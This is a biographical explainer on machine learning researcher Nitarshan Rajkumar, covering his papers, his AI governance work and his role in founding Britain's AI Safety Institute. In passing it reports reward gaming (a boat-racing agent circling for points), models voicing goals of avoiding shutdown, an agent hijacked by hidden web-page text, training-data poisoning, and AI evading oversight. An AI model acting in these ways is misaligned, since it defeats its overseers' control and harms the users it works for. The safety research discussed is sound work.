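# Nitarshan Rajkumar: from machine learning research to AI policy in Britain and the EU

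## Who is Nitarshan Rajkumar, and what did he research in machine learning?

Nitarshan Rajkumar is a machine learning researcher who moved into AI policy, first for the British government and later for the European Union. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Rajkumar studied it in Montréal and Cambridge, and from 2020 to 2022 he co-wrote papers that test what such programs learn and how reliably. He then paused his doctorate to advise the UK's technology secretary. By 2025 he was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

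His biographies give no start or end dates, so the dates here come from his papers and the histories of the organisations he worked for.

| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| Before October 2020 | Software engineer at Airbnb and at startups |
| October 2020 and June 2021 | At Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal, where he took his master's |
| April 2022 | At the University of Cambridge, where he began a PhD |
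| 2023 | Senior Policy Adviser to the UK Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose department dates from February 2023 |
| By July 2025 | Vice-chair in the drafting of the EU Code of Practice |
| February 2025 or later | Visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's undated biography, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, lists the three policy posts. It dates from February 2025 or later, because it uses the name AI Security Institute, which the British testing body adopted that month.

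### Training

Rajkumar earned his undergraduate degree in software engineering and computer science at the University of Waterloo, with an exchange at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He also worked at startups in Toronto and San Francisco and at a financial firm in New York. He then spent a few years at Airbnb, working on site speed and fraud prevention. After that he moved into research with a master's at the Université de Montréal and Mila, where he worked on reinforcement learning with his supervisor, Laurent Charlin. Mila's page *Nitarshan Rajkumar* lists him as an alumnus, along with his later papers on AI agents and governance.

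Ferenc Huszár and David Krueger supervised Rajkumar's PhD at Cambridge, and a scholarship from Twitter paid for it. His undated profile at the university's Computational and Biological Learning Lab, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, gives his focus as "empirical approaches to understanding how deep learning works, especially at scale". It also mentions an interest in "policy considerations for the responsible development of AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. So he was already interested in policy while he still presented himself as a technical researcher. The Cambridge profile calls him a PhD student and the later Oxford biography calls him a PhD candidate, but neither mentions a finished doctorate.

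A bibliographic database entry, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, lists at least nine papers between 2019 and 2024. Four of his technical papers give a fair picture of his research. In deep learning, researchers train neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until a measure of error, called the loss, gets small. Nobody has a complete theory of why the trained networks work as well as they do, and Rajkumar and his co-authors studied the problem by experiment. They trained or queried many models, changed one thing at a time, and measured the results. The models, now outdated, were small image classifiers, players of Atari games, and OpenAI's language models of 2020 and 2021.

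### Turning questions into database queries

Rajkumar led one of the four papers, *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau, 2022). According to its acknowledgements, he did the error analysis, most of the writing, and every experiment except those in which the model saw worked examples. Raymond Li ran those, and Dzmitry Bahdanau supervised.

SQL is the standard language for getting information out of a database. A text-to-SQL program translates a question in ordinary English into SQL. In 2022 the usual way to build one was to fine-tune a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text, by training it further on thousands of questions paired with correct queries. Rajkumar and colleagues instead used Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with extra training on computer code, without fine-tuning it. They varied only the prompt,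 the text that the model receives and continues.

One of their examples uses a small database about high-school students, with a table called Highschooler that has columns for ID, name and grade. The question is what Kyle's ID is, and a correct query is `SELECT ID FROM Highschooler WHERE name = 'Kyle'`.

If the prompt contains only the question, Codex has to guess the table's name, and a sensible guess such as "Students" would make the query fail. Adding a list of the tables and their columns mostly removes the need to guess. The list can be replaced with the commands that originally created the tables, which also show whether a column holds text or numbers and how the tables link to one another. The prompt can also include the first three rows of each table. Kyle is not in those rows, but Jordan, Gabriel and Tiffany are, so Codex can infer that the name column holds capitalised first names.

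Rajkumar scored the prompts on Spider, a benchmark (a shared set of test questions) for this task. Its development set, which researchers use while building a system, has 1,034 questions over 20 databases, according to *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL* (2023). A query passes on execution accuracy if it returns the same result as the reference query. Test-suite accuracy is stricter because the query must also return the right result on other databases with the same layout, which catches queries that were right by luck.

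| What the prompt contained | Valid SQL | Execution accuracy | Test-suite accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 14.0% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| Plus a list of tables and columns | 83.8% | 56.8% | 47.5% |
| Plus the table-creating commands instead | 89.8% | 59.9% | 50.0% |
| Those commands and 3 rows per table | 91.6% | 67.0% | 55.1% |
| Those commands and 10 rows per table | 91.2% | 63.3% | 52.4% |

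Codex's accuracy rose from 8% with the bare question to 67% with more information in the prompt, without any additional training. Anyone who had tested it with only the question would have concluded that it could hardly do the task. But accuracy fell when the prompt included ten rows per table instead of three.

The 67% score roughly matched the best fine-tuned system of December 2020, which scored 68%, but fell well short of the best one at the time of writing, which scored 79.1%. The largest GPT-3 model, without the extra training on code, scored 26.3%.

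Rajkumar also reviewed 100 queries that ran but failed the stricter score. Some were plainly wrong. Asked how many models the American Motor Company makes, Codex filtered on maker number 1 instead of looking the company up by name, which works only if the company has that number. But he judged 31 of the 100 acceptable. Asked to list conductors by years of work, Codex returned the years along with the names, and the benchmark counted that as an error. Extrapolated from the sample, such cases make up 11.3% of all predictions, so counting them as correct would raise the stricter score from 55% to about 66%. Part of the measured gap between Codex and the fine-tuned models it was compared with therefore came from the scoring, although the estimate rests on only 100 queries and a human reader's judgment of what is acceptable, and the paper has no matching count for the fine-tuned models.

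Codex might have seen Spider's answers during training, because it learned from GitHub, where Spider's development set is posted. Rajkumar and colleagues prompted it with verbatim fragments of the answer file, and it failed to continue them. Its queries were also very different in style from the reference queries. The best prompt still reached 60.2% on a variant of Spider that was not publicly on GitHub and whose questions no longer name the columns. These results don't rule out that Codex had seen the data, but memorization alone would not easily explain why it did so badly when given only the question. Rajkumar and colleagues did not use Spider's hidden test set, because that would have meant sending its questions to OpenAI, where they might end up in later training data.

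Li ran experiments with worked examples in the prompt. On questions about US geography, Codex with up to 40 examples did much better than a smaller model fine-tuned on the same examples. The smaller model scored 85.7% when fine-tuned on the full training set of 549 examples.

By July 2023, *C3* (2023) listed a score well above 67% on the same development set: 82.8%, for a method by Pourreza and Rafiei built on the later model GPT-4. *AGENTIQL* (2025) still used Spider.

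### Predicting how a network will do on new data

Rajkumar was the fourth of eight authors on the earliest of the four papers, which dates from his time at Mila. It concerns generalisation, which is how well a network does on data it did not see in training. A network can get every training image right and still make many mistakes on new ones. The difference between the two error rates is the generalisation gap. Theorists have proposed many quantities, computed from the trained network, that should be large when the gap is large. Some depend on the size of the weights, and others on how far the weights can shift before performance gets worse.

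An earlier large study, by Jiang and colleagues, had graded such measures on their average success. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that an average hides failures, and that a theory which holds in most cases and reverses in others has not explained much. They trained pairs of networks that were identical except for one setting, say two layers against three, and checked whether the network with the larger value of the measure also had the larger gap. If G and G′ are the two gaps and C and C′ the two values of the measure, the sign-error is

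½ · E[1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)],

where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and E is the average over repeated training runs. The formula comes to the share of comparisons that the measure gets wrong: 0 is perfect, 1 is always wrong, and a coin flip gets 0.5.

For the next step, Dziugaite and colleagues reported each measure's worst-case sign-error instead of its average. A measure that is right every time in nine experimental settings and wrong every time in the tenth has an average sign-error of 0.1, which looks excellent, but a worst-case sign-error of 1. They tested 24 measures this way, with about 1.6 million comparisons, using networks trained on two standard sets of small images.

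Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time in at least one setting. Most handled changes in the amount of training data well, but nearly all failed when depth, the number of layers, changed. One of the better measures predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. The measures could hardly be tested on width, because only 328 of the 4,000 pairs of settings that differed in width showed a difference in the gap larger than random noise.

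Judging a measure by the worst of thousands of settings is a harsh standard, and several measures did well in 90% of the settings. Many of the failures on depth came from one of the two image sets, where the small networks overfitted badly. None of these measures was yet a general law, but some remained useful within limits, and the worst-case method helps to find those limits.

### Learning Atari games from little play

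Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a reward such as a game score as feedback. It usually takes an enormous amount of practice. In *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues tried to reduce that amount by first training the program on recordings of play without the scores. Rajkumar was the second of eight authors and one of the paper's two contacts.

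During this pretraining the network learned to answer three kinds of question about a game. Given the present screen and a move, what comes next? Given two successive screens, which move came between them? And which move leads most quickly towards a chosen situation? The program then played for 100,000 steps, about two hours of human play, this time with the score. The researchers tested it on 26 Atari games and put the results on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player:

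(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

The median score across the 26 games was 0.343 without pretraining and 0.679 with it. A larger network with more recordings reached 0.753 and beat the human score in 9 of the games. A rival method reached 0.809, but it used 4 billion steps of play, or more than eight years' worth, while the larger network used 6 million, or about four and a half days' worth.

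The "two hours" doesn't include the recordings, some of which came from programs that played fairly well. The programs that made the recordings for the 0.679 result had a median of up to 0.618, so the gain over them was modest. A different run is more convincing, because its recordings came from programs barely better than random, with a median of 0.028, and the pretrained program still reached 0.589. Recordings of purely random play did not raise the median at all.

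Schwarzer and colleagues also tested different combinations of the three pretraining tasks. Predicting the next screen, used alone, gave a median score of 0.009, far below the score with no pretraining. The network had begun to give different screens nearly the same internal description, which made prediction easy but the descriptions useless. Adding the task of identifying the move between two screens prevented this, and the two tasks together scored 0.629.

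### Sorting training data by how a network learns it

At Cambridge, Rajkumar was the second of five authors on *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui et al., 2022), a paper about training data. Large collections of training images contain wrong labels, damaged pictures and odd cases, far too many for people to check by hand. The paper introduced an efficient way to sort them, based on how quickly a network learns each kind.

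They began with small sets of known examples, 250 of each kind. Most were easy to make. Giving a picture a random label produces a mislabelled example, and adding noise produces a corrupted one. They mixed these into the training data and recorded the loss on every example after each pass through the data. The loss on a typical picture of a balloon drops early, while the loss on a mislabelled one stays high for a long time because nothing else the network learns helps it predict the wrong label. To classify an unknown example, the method finds the 20 known examples with the most similar loss curves and assigns the most common category among them.

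On held-back examples whose kind was known, the vote was right about 82% of the time for the four kinds that are easiest to tell apart, and about 78% when two kinds with overlapping curves were added. The researchers also used the method to correct labels during training, by mixing the given label with the network's prediction according to how likely the label was to be wrong. When very many labels were wrong, this gave 59% accuracy on a standard ten-class image set, against 47% for a specialised method. In another test, the network trained only on examples that looked clean and that it had not yet learned, and training was about ten times faster than with random selection.

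Siddiqui and colleagues gave a talk on the work in May 2023 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, which marked it as a top-25% paper. The 82% figure calls for caution because the researchers built the test examples in the same way as the known ones, and real labelling mistakes are rarely random. People confuse a wolf with a husky more often than with an unrelated object, for example. The experiments covered only images, and the method cannot distinguish between kinds of example with similar loss curves.

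## What has he argued about how AI should be governed?

From 2023 to 2025 Rajkumar co-wrote six papers on governing AI. Alan Chan, a researcher at Mila and later at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, led five of them, and Rajkumar led none. All six list his affiliation as the University of Cambridge, although some appeared while he was advising the British government. He had between two and 32 co-authors on each paper, and although he put his name to the positions in them, the papers don't identify which ideas were his. His Cambridge profile doesn't include any policy positions.

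### Why agents need attention early

Most of the six papers concern AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. In February 2023, when few people used agents, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) argued that researchers should work out what could go wrong before companies deployed agents widely. Rajkumar is fifth of the 22 authors, who are listed in a partly random order, and one of 11 credited with major contributions to the writing.

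Chan and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree. Four properties increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: people give the system a goal without telling it how to get there.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if someone had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

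Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses the papers, reads them and writes the review. A system that does all of this from just a topic is more agentic. They call a factory robot autonomous but not agentic because, although it can run for a long time without an operator, it does only what its makers intended.

Some of the harms they expected would build up slowly. For instance, a rent-setting program may have helped push up rents across the United States, although no single decision it made looked important. People could also lose control of collective decisions, either because institutions hand over tasks such as tax policy to systems nobody fully understands, or because the companies that own the systems gain even more power. Other harms could come from behaviour that nobody intended. A program trained to get a high score in a boat-racing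 game learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Chan and colleagues also cited early evidence that reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or avoiding shutdown, but they cautioned that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

One objection is that calling software an agent lets its makers escape responsibility. They replied that the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and that people can be held responsible for their software in the same way. Another objection is that researchers have often overestimated the pace of AI. They answered that bigger models, with more data and computing power, would probably become noticeably more agentic even without a breakthrough. That forecast has held up well. Two years later, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*,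 Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) cited OpenAI's Operator, an agent that compares products and buys them through a web browser.

The 2023 paper gives only rough outlines of its remedies, which include limits on computing power and a ban on highly agentic systems in fields such as energy, finance and criminal justice. It also criticises the EU's draft AI Act and Britain's planned sector-by-sector approach for not covering the development of agentic systems.

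### Charging developers for training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, March 2023) made a much more specific proposal. It is probably the best guide to Rajkumar's own views among his papers because it has only three authors, although he is listed last.

AI companies train models on text and images copied from the internet and keep the revenue. The three authors argued that this is unfair to the people who made the material and could also damage the sources. For example, a site such as Stack Exchange loses advertising income if people ask a chatbot instead of visiting it. A public body that controlled most of the data would have a great deal of bargaining power, while one person who withholds their data has none because the model will hardly be worse without it.

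They proposed a national data trust, a legal arrangement in which a board manages data on the public's behalf. The trust would scrape the internet, document what it collected, and license the data to commercial developers. It would also seek data that nobody can scrape, such as Google's and Meta's user data. In return, developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from their models. They left the rate to negotiation. The money would go into funds for the people whose work is used to train the models, much as Canada puts a levy on cassettes and CDs and passes the proceeds to Canadian artists. Payments would grow as AI took over more paid work.

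They thought banning scraping was infeasible, and it would also have hurt researchers and archivists. Instead, a developer would promise to use only the trust's data, and the trust would check the promise in three ways.

The first check is whether the developer used the trust's data. The trust would hide inputs in the data, each paired with a secret response. A model trained on the data should answer each input with its secret response, and other models should almost never do so. Earlier research had shown that changing 0.01% of a collection of captioned images can be enough to make a model give a chosen caption to a chosen image.

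The trust also has to find out whether the developer used anything else. The developer would hand over copies of the model saved during training, W₀, W₁, …, W_T, and a record of the data used in each step. The trust would pick some of the steps, repeat the training from Wᵢ, and compare its result with the developer's Wᵢ₊₁. If the two differed too much, it would reject the record. It would also test whether W₀ was random, in case the developer had started from a model it had already trained in secret.

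Finally, the trust would check that the model on sale is the one it inspected. A cloud company could do this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with the trust's copy.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan, as Chan and colleagues largely admitted. They did not know whether any way of hiding the pairs would meet their requirements. Repeating every training step would mean retraining the whole model, and nobody had a provably secure way to choose a sample of steps. The trust could do little if a developer ran the model on its own machines and nobody else had the final weights. Developers would also need a reason to sign up. A law could require the trust's permission for commercial training, or the trust could offer a label like Fair Trade's and legal access to material that developers could not otherwise license.

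The trust would also lose bargaining power if models could learn from text written by other models. The authors proposed setting it up soon, but that does not solve the problem. They also considered a law forcing technology companies to transfer their users' data to the trust. That would put a huge amount of personal information in one public body, but they argued that private, unaccountable control of the data is far worse. To keep politicians from interfering, they wanted the trust to be as independent as a central bank and perhaps to have a share of the royalties.

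### Keeping track of agents

The comparison with employers only works if somebody can find out whose agent did the damage. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), on which Rajkumar was eighth of 12 authors, examines three ways to make this possible. It concentrates on deployers, the companies that run agents for users, because they can already see an agent's inputs and outputs.

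An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output, such as a line in the request it sends to a bank. It may show only that an agent is involved, or it may show which one. Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and can pause a large payment until the user approves it. It doesn't require anyone to keep records, but it catches only problems that software can recognise immediately. Activity logs record what an agent did so that investigators can study it later. They matter most for harms that emerge slowly. If a company tells an agent to keep finding the best job candidates, a bias in its choices may become clear only after years and across many companies, so some logs would have to outlast the agent.

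All of this could turn into surveillance. Once agents handle a person's shopping, email and banking, a record of what the agents do is close to a record of the person's life. Extending the checks to agents that people run themselves would be worse, because a handful of cloud companies would be watching much of society. Power could also become more concentrated if banks accepted only agents from certified deployers, because users would have to go to those deployers, however badly they behaved.

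Chan and colleagues replied that how much information is collected should depend on the risk, and that investigators should see only what they need, which may be just summary statistics. They suggested starting with voluntary standards and free software for adding identifiers to agents that people run at home. Their model was Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. Free identifiers would make people less dependent on large deployers, but they would do little about surveillance, since even more agents would carry a label. The paper does not call for immediate adoption of any of the three measures.

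### Following one payment

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), on which Rajkumar was sixth of 10 authors, describes the identifier in more detail. The ID belongs to an "instance", roughly one chat session, rather than to a whole product such as ChatGPT, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

The paper treats payments, the issuing of IDs and the tracing of incidents separately. Put together for an imaginary travel agent, they would work like this:

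1. A user opens a new session. The deployer creates an identifier of the form `system:instance`, say `travel-4:83F2`. The first part is the same for everyone who uses the system, and the second is unique to the session.
2. The deployer adds a description of the system and a link to its past incidents.
3. The agent starts a second agent to pay for a hotel. The second agent gets its own ID, with a link back to the first.
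4. The second agent sends the payment request and its ID. The payment company checks that nobody altered the ID on the way, that it really comes from the deployer, and that it belongs to this agent and not to an impostor.
5. The company stores the ID with its record of the payment.
6. The hotel turns out to be fake. The company sends the ID to the deployer, which finds the session and follows the link to the first agent. There it discovers that hidden text on a web page had hijacked the agent. It shuts down both agents and tells the user.

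Existing encryption, digital signatures and standards for labelling content could handle the checks in step 4. If the user had been the fraudster, the police could have asked the deployer for its logs, with a warrant if necessary.

Without IDs, the payment company would still have an access token, a code that identifies a user or device, but the token works only for that one service. The police could also trace the internet address. In a similar example about scam phone calls, Chan and colleagues conceded that IDs might save investigators time without making anything new possible.

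Criminals would rather run agents without IDs. The authors suggested that services could slow down such agents or refuse them large payments. But an agent can also use a website the way a person does, by clicking through its pages. To detect these agents, the authors suggested tests such as CAPTCHAs, which are meant to tell people from software, though they admitted that better AI could make these tests useless. IDs would therefore help more with careless users and hijacked agents than with determined criminals.

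IDs could also do harm. Someone might steal one and get an innocent user blamed, so the authors did not want investigators to rely on an ID alone. If most services came to trust only agents with IDs, people who disliked the system would have little choice but to join it. For now, they recommended limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact people, and said services should still admit agents without IDs.

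### Beyond IDs

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) sets out a research agenda for technical analysis and tools that support AI governance. Rajkumar was 21st of 33 authors, and according to a note on the first page, authors do not necessarily endorse all of it, so the paper is poor evidence of his own opinions.

Its main addition is a map of unsolved problems. The map sorts them by what people need to be able to do, such as assess a system, get access to it or verify a claim about it, and by what they need to do it to, which may be data, computing power, models or systems in use. Two of the problems are how to verify training data and how to prove that a developer trained a model the way it claims. The data trust depends on solving both, so its enforcement gap remained more than a year later. Reuel and colleagues also responded to the objection that technical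 fixes cannot settle political questions. They said that solving every problem on the map would still not solve AI governance, and that some of the tools could be used for surveillance.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, on which Rajkumar was fourth of eight authors, treats IDs as one of a larger set of tools outside the agent. It compares this approach to road safety, which depends on traffic lights as well as driving lessons. Several of the other tools would help with the fake hotel. "Identity binding" would link the agent to a person or company accountable for it, without necessarily making the name public. A certificate could show the payment company that someone regularly reviews the agent's actions. A separate channel for agents would let the company cut them all off during an attack while people kept paying, and a "rollback" would return the money.

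Easy refunds could make developers and users careless, so Chan and colleagues suggested insurance with premiums or deductibles. Certificates may also be unreliable, since one study found that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than sites without one. Chan and colleagues proposed supervising the certifiers, but that supervision would also have to work.

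### Have agent IDs caught on?

Other researchers have supported the idea, but there is little evidence of its use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments back standards under which agents identify themselves and the developer accountable for them. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes visibility a priority for developers and regulators, and describes it as still limited. Kolt co-wrote the visibility paper and the ID paper, so his support is not independent. Neither work shows that a bank or an AI company has started using such IDs.

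Chan, Rajkumar and their co-authors raised further difficulties themselves in 2025. An ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. A service that deals with both agents and ordinary programs cannot easily demand one, because ordinary programs have none. Leaked records could also show attackers which agents are worth targeting. But they also suggested that an ID could be part of the notice the EU's AI Act requires when people are dealing with an AI system.

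Related tools have had more support from industry. Google, for example, recruited large companies as partners for A2A, its protocol for communication between agents. But in June 2026, *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey, 2026) listed 62 capabilities still missing from Agentverse, a platform for running agents, in areas including security and the ability to observe what agents do. The audit covered only one platform, and it assessed agent infrastructure in general, not IDs in particular.

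## What did he do in the British government?

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, recruited Rajkumar to her department (DSIT) in April 2023, and he paused his PhD to join, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived that June to chair the taskforce, Rajkumar was by Hogarth's count the only researcher with experience of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth wrote in the report that Rajkumar had "materially influenced many of the bold efforts" Britain was making to invest in AI safety, but he didn't list them. The report was partly a recruitment appeal ("We need more Nitarshans!"), so Hogarth had a reason to hold him up as an example.

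### His dates and his job

In August 2024 Rajkumar announced that he had left the civil service "after two years", but April 2023 to August 2024 is only 16 months. The technology news site UKTN reported in *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* that he had advised both DSIT and its predecessor, which may explain the difference. DSIT was created in February 2023, so he would have started before then, perhaps part-time while he was still a student. But UKTN doesn't give a starting date or name the earlier department, and Rajkumar may have rounded up. Only his work from April 2023 onwards is dated by someone who worked with him.

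Rajkumar's title was Senior Policy Adviser to the Secretary of State. A colleague described him as a "civil servant", which suggests he held an ordinary civil service post rather than being a special adviser, although special advisers are technically temporary civil servants too. Policy advisers in the civil service gather evidence, set out options for ministers, draft papers and work out details with other departments. They must be politically impartial, and they normally stay on when the government changes. Special advisers are a minister's personal and political appointments. They can help with party business and the press, and they lose their jobs when the minister leaves office.

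He could only advise in either kind of post. Donelan and the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, made the decisions and answered for them in Parliament. Advice to ministers is usually confidential, so it is hard to tell how much of what they decided came from him.

### From taskforce to institute

Sunak and Donelan announced the taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. They first called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large models that companies use to build many products. The minutes of the AI Council (2023), a group of outside experts who advised the government, show that a civil servant, DSIT's Head of Digital Regulation, briefed members on 26 April as the taskforce's head. If Rajkumar had been advising since 2022, he could have helped make the case for the taskforce, but if he started in April 2023, he arrived in the month it launched.

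Hogarth became chair two months later and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built such models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. His holdings included a stake in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Hogarth's first problem was staff. He measured progress in years of experience with frontier AI. Rajkumar had three, and after 11 weeks the team had more than 50 in total. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, agreed to become research director, and David Krueger, one of Rajkumar's PhD supervisors, helped to plan the research. Ollie Ilott came from the Prime Minister's office to direct the taskforce. The taskforce also brought in outside groups such as ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Hogarth credited the hiring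 to "a huge push by the Taskforce team" and did not single out Rajkumar.

The researchers also needed models to test. Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce access to theirs. He had met the heads of all three companies at Downing Street in 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, traces the institute back to that meeting. Neither Hogarth nor the New York Times credits Rajkumar with obtaining the access.

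In November 2023 the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Its mandate is in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The taskforce's researchers moved to the institute, while its work on using AI in public services and building up British AI stayed in the department. The institute had three jobs: to test advanced AI systems, do research on making them safe, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The first tests were to cover four areas:

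- misuse, for example in cybercrime or to acquire weapons;
- effects on society, including bias and manipulation;
- how well a system's safeguards hold up against attack;
- loss of control, for example if a system deceives its operators or copies itself.

The government did not make AISI a regulator. The institute would not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release one. The companies had promised the taskforce access, so the government still had to ask them to extend it to the institute. No law obliged them to agree, and Donelan told a parliamentary committee that the government planned no AI bill in that session. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

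### The summit at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the risks of frontier AI. The countries present also agreed to support a report on the state of the science. Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, where Rajkumar had done his master's, chaired the writing group, and AISI provided the secretariat. AISI would also share its test results with other countries where it could do so safely. Donelan called the agreement on testing models before their release a "landmark agreement", though none of the agreements made at the summit was legally binding.

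The UK government had put Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black in charge of preparing for the summit as the Prime Minister's representatives. Clifford was an investor who chaired the state research agency ARIA, and Black had been a diplomatic negotiator for Britain at the G7 and G20. Their task was to bring countries, companies and experts together. UKTN calls Rajkumar "a leading figure behind" the summit, and his Oxford biography credits him with "co-creating" it. He was one of the few people in the department who could judge the technical claims, so he plausibly played a substantial part, but neither source specifies what he drafted or negotiated.

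Summits followed in Seoul and Paris, and the emphasis on safety weakened. In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, and the US Vice President, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. By late 2026 a British prime minister was again seeking an international agreement on AI safety. Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the group in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under the compact, people would stay in control of AI, developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts would check their work.

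### Computers for researchers

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together, which few universities can afford. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers access to publicly funded machines. Its first two machines were Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government announced Isambard-AI in September 2023. Two months later, it promised AISI priority access to the AIRR and raised the total budget from £100 million to £300 million.

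Rajkumar listed AIRR among the things he had spent his two years creating. His biography credits him more broadly with helping to create "the UK's supercomputing programme". That is too broad, because Isambard-AI is the fourth in a series of Isambard supercomputers that Bristol has built over more than a decade. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* credits the machine to a team under Simon McIntosh-Smith, with Sadaf Alam as its chief designer, and to the companies HPE and NVIDIA. An account of building a computer might not mention an adviser who helped to get the funding, but of the three projects, this is the one for which Rajkumar's claim has the least support from others.

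The computer itself has been popular. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips at roughly £25,000 each, or about £136 million in chips alone, and nearly 4,000 people used it in its first year. Every call for applications drew more requests than it could meet. One group trained a language model that handles Welsh and Cornish, and another is studying the earliest stages of Alzheimer's disease. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used it to show that a few hundred doctored documents in the training data are enough to compromise a language model. (Rajkumar's proposed data trust would have relied on the same weakness to mark its data.)

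Bristol is now adding storage and a service that runs AI models for users, and has begun planning a successor. AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, says the computing in AIRR and a related programme for even larger machines is worth more than £1.5 billion.

### Departure and tributes

Rajkumar announced his departure on X in August 2024, a month after Labour won the general election and Donelan's party left office. He called the work "an honour and a privilege" and wrote that he would keep working on "advancing global progress in AI". He gave no reason for leaving. His EU appointment came later.

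Clifford wrote that "few people deserve more credit" than Rajkumar for the growth of the government's AI expertise over the previous 18 months. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar "did an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen". The rest of Hogarth's tribute repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from his progress report of the year before about what an "earnest, incredibly hardworking technical expert" can achieve in public service, so the tribute and the report are closer to one endorsement than two. People are rarely critical in farewell messages, and both men had worked on the same projects as Rajkumar, but they were also in a much better position than any journalist to know what he had done.

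### Did he co-found the institute?

Rajkumar is one of several people credited with helping to create the institute. The New York Times wrote that Sunak "created" it and that Hogarth "cofounded" it. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) credits Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI, with a "key role" in setting it up. UKTN called Rajkumar the institute's "co-creator" in one sentence and "one of the founding members" in the next.

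Sunak and Donelan decided to create AISI and funded it, so they could be called its founders, though a government body doesn't have founders in the way a company does. Rajkumar was an adviser, and he may have arrived only after Sunak and Donelan had decided to set up the taskforce. The institute's founding paper names Hogarth as chair and doesn't mention Rajkumar, although governments seldom name advisers in such papers.

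Rajkumar can fairly be called a co-founder if the term covers the small group who turned the idea into a working organisation. He was in the department before Hogarth, he had technical knowledge that Hogarth found in nobody else there, and Hogarth himself gives him much of the credit. But "co-founded" could wrongly suggest that he was one of two or three people in charge, so "one of the founding members" is more accurate.

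### The institute after he left

In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud (Kyle, 2025). The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

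Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, objected that this could leave many harms to people unaddressed. When the government announced the change, Hogarth had insisted that the focus had been on security from the start. Meyer (2025) quotes both men in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Hogarth's claim is only partly right, because the founding paper lists bias and discrimination among the first things to test. The institute has not lost interest in AI escaping human control, although Meyer thought it was doing so. In late 2026 its research areas included controlling AI systems that may not behave as intended, and measuring whether they can copy themselves or evade oversight.

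The organisation around it has changed more. Burnham's government abolished DSIT in July 2026, and Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* describes AISI as having moved closer to the Prime Minister, though AISI's website still places it in DSIT. De Zoete became director in August. Hogarth remained chair, and in September Jade Leung, who had succeeded Clifford as the Prime Minister's AI adviser, became vice-chair. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

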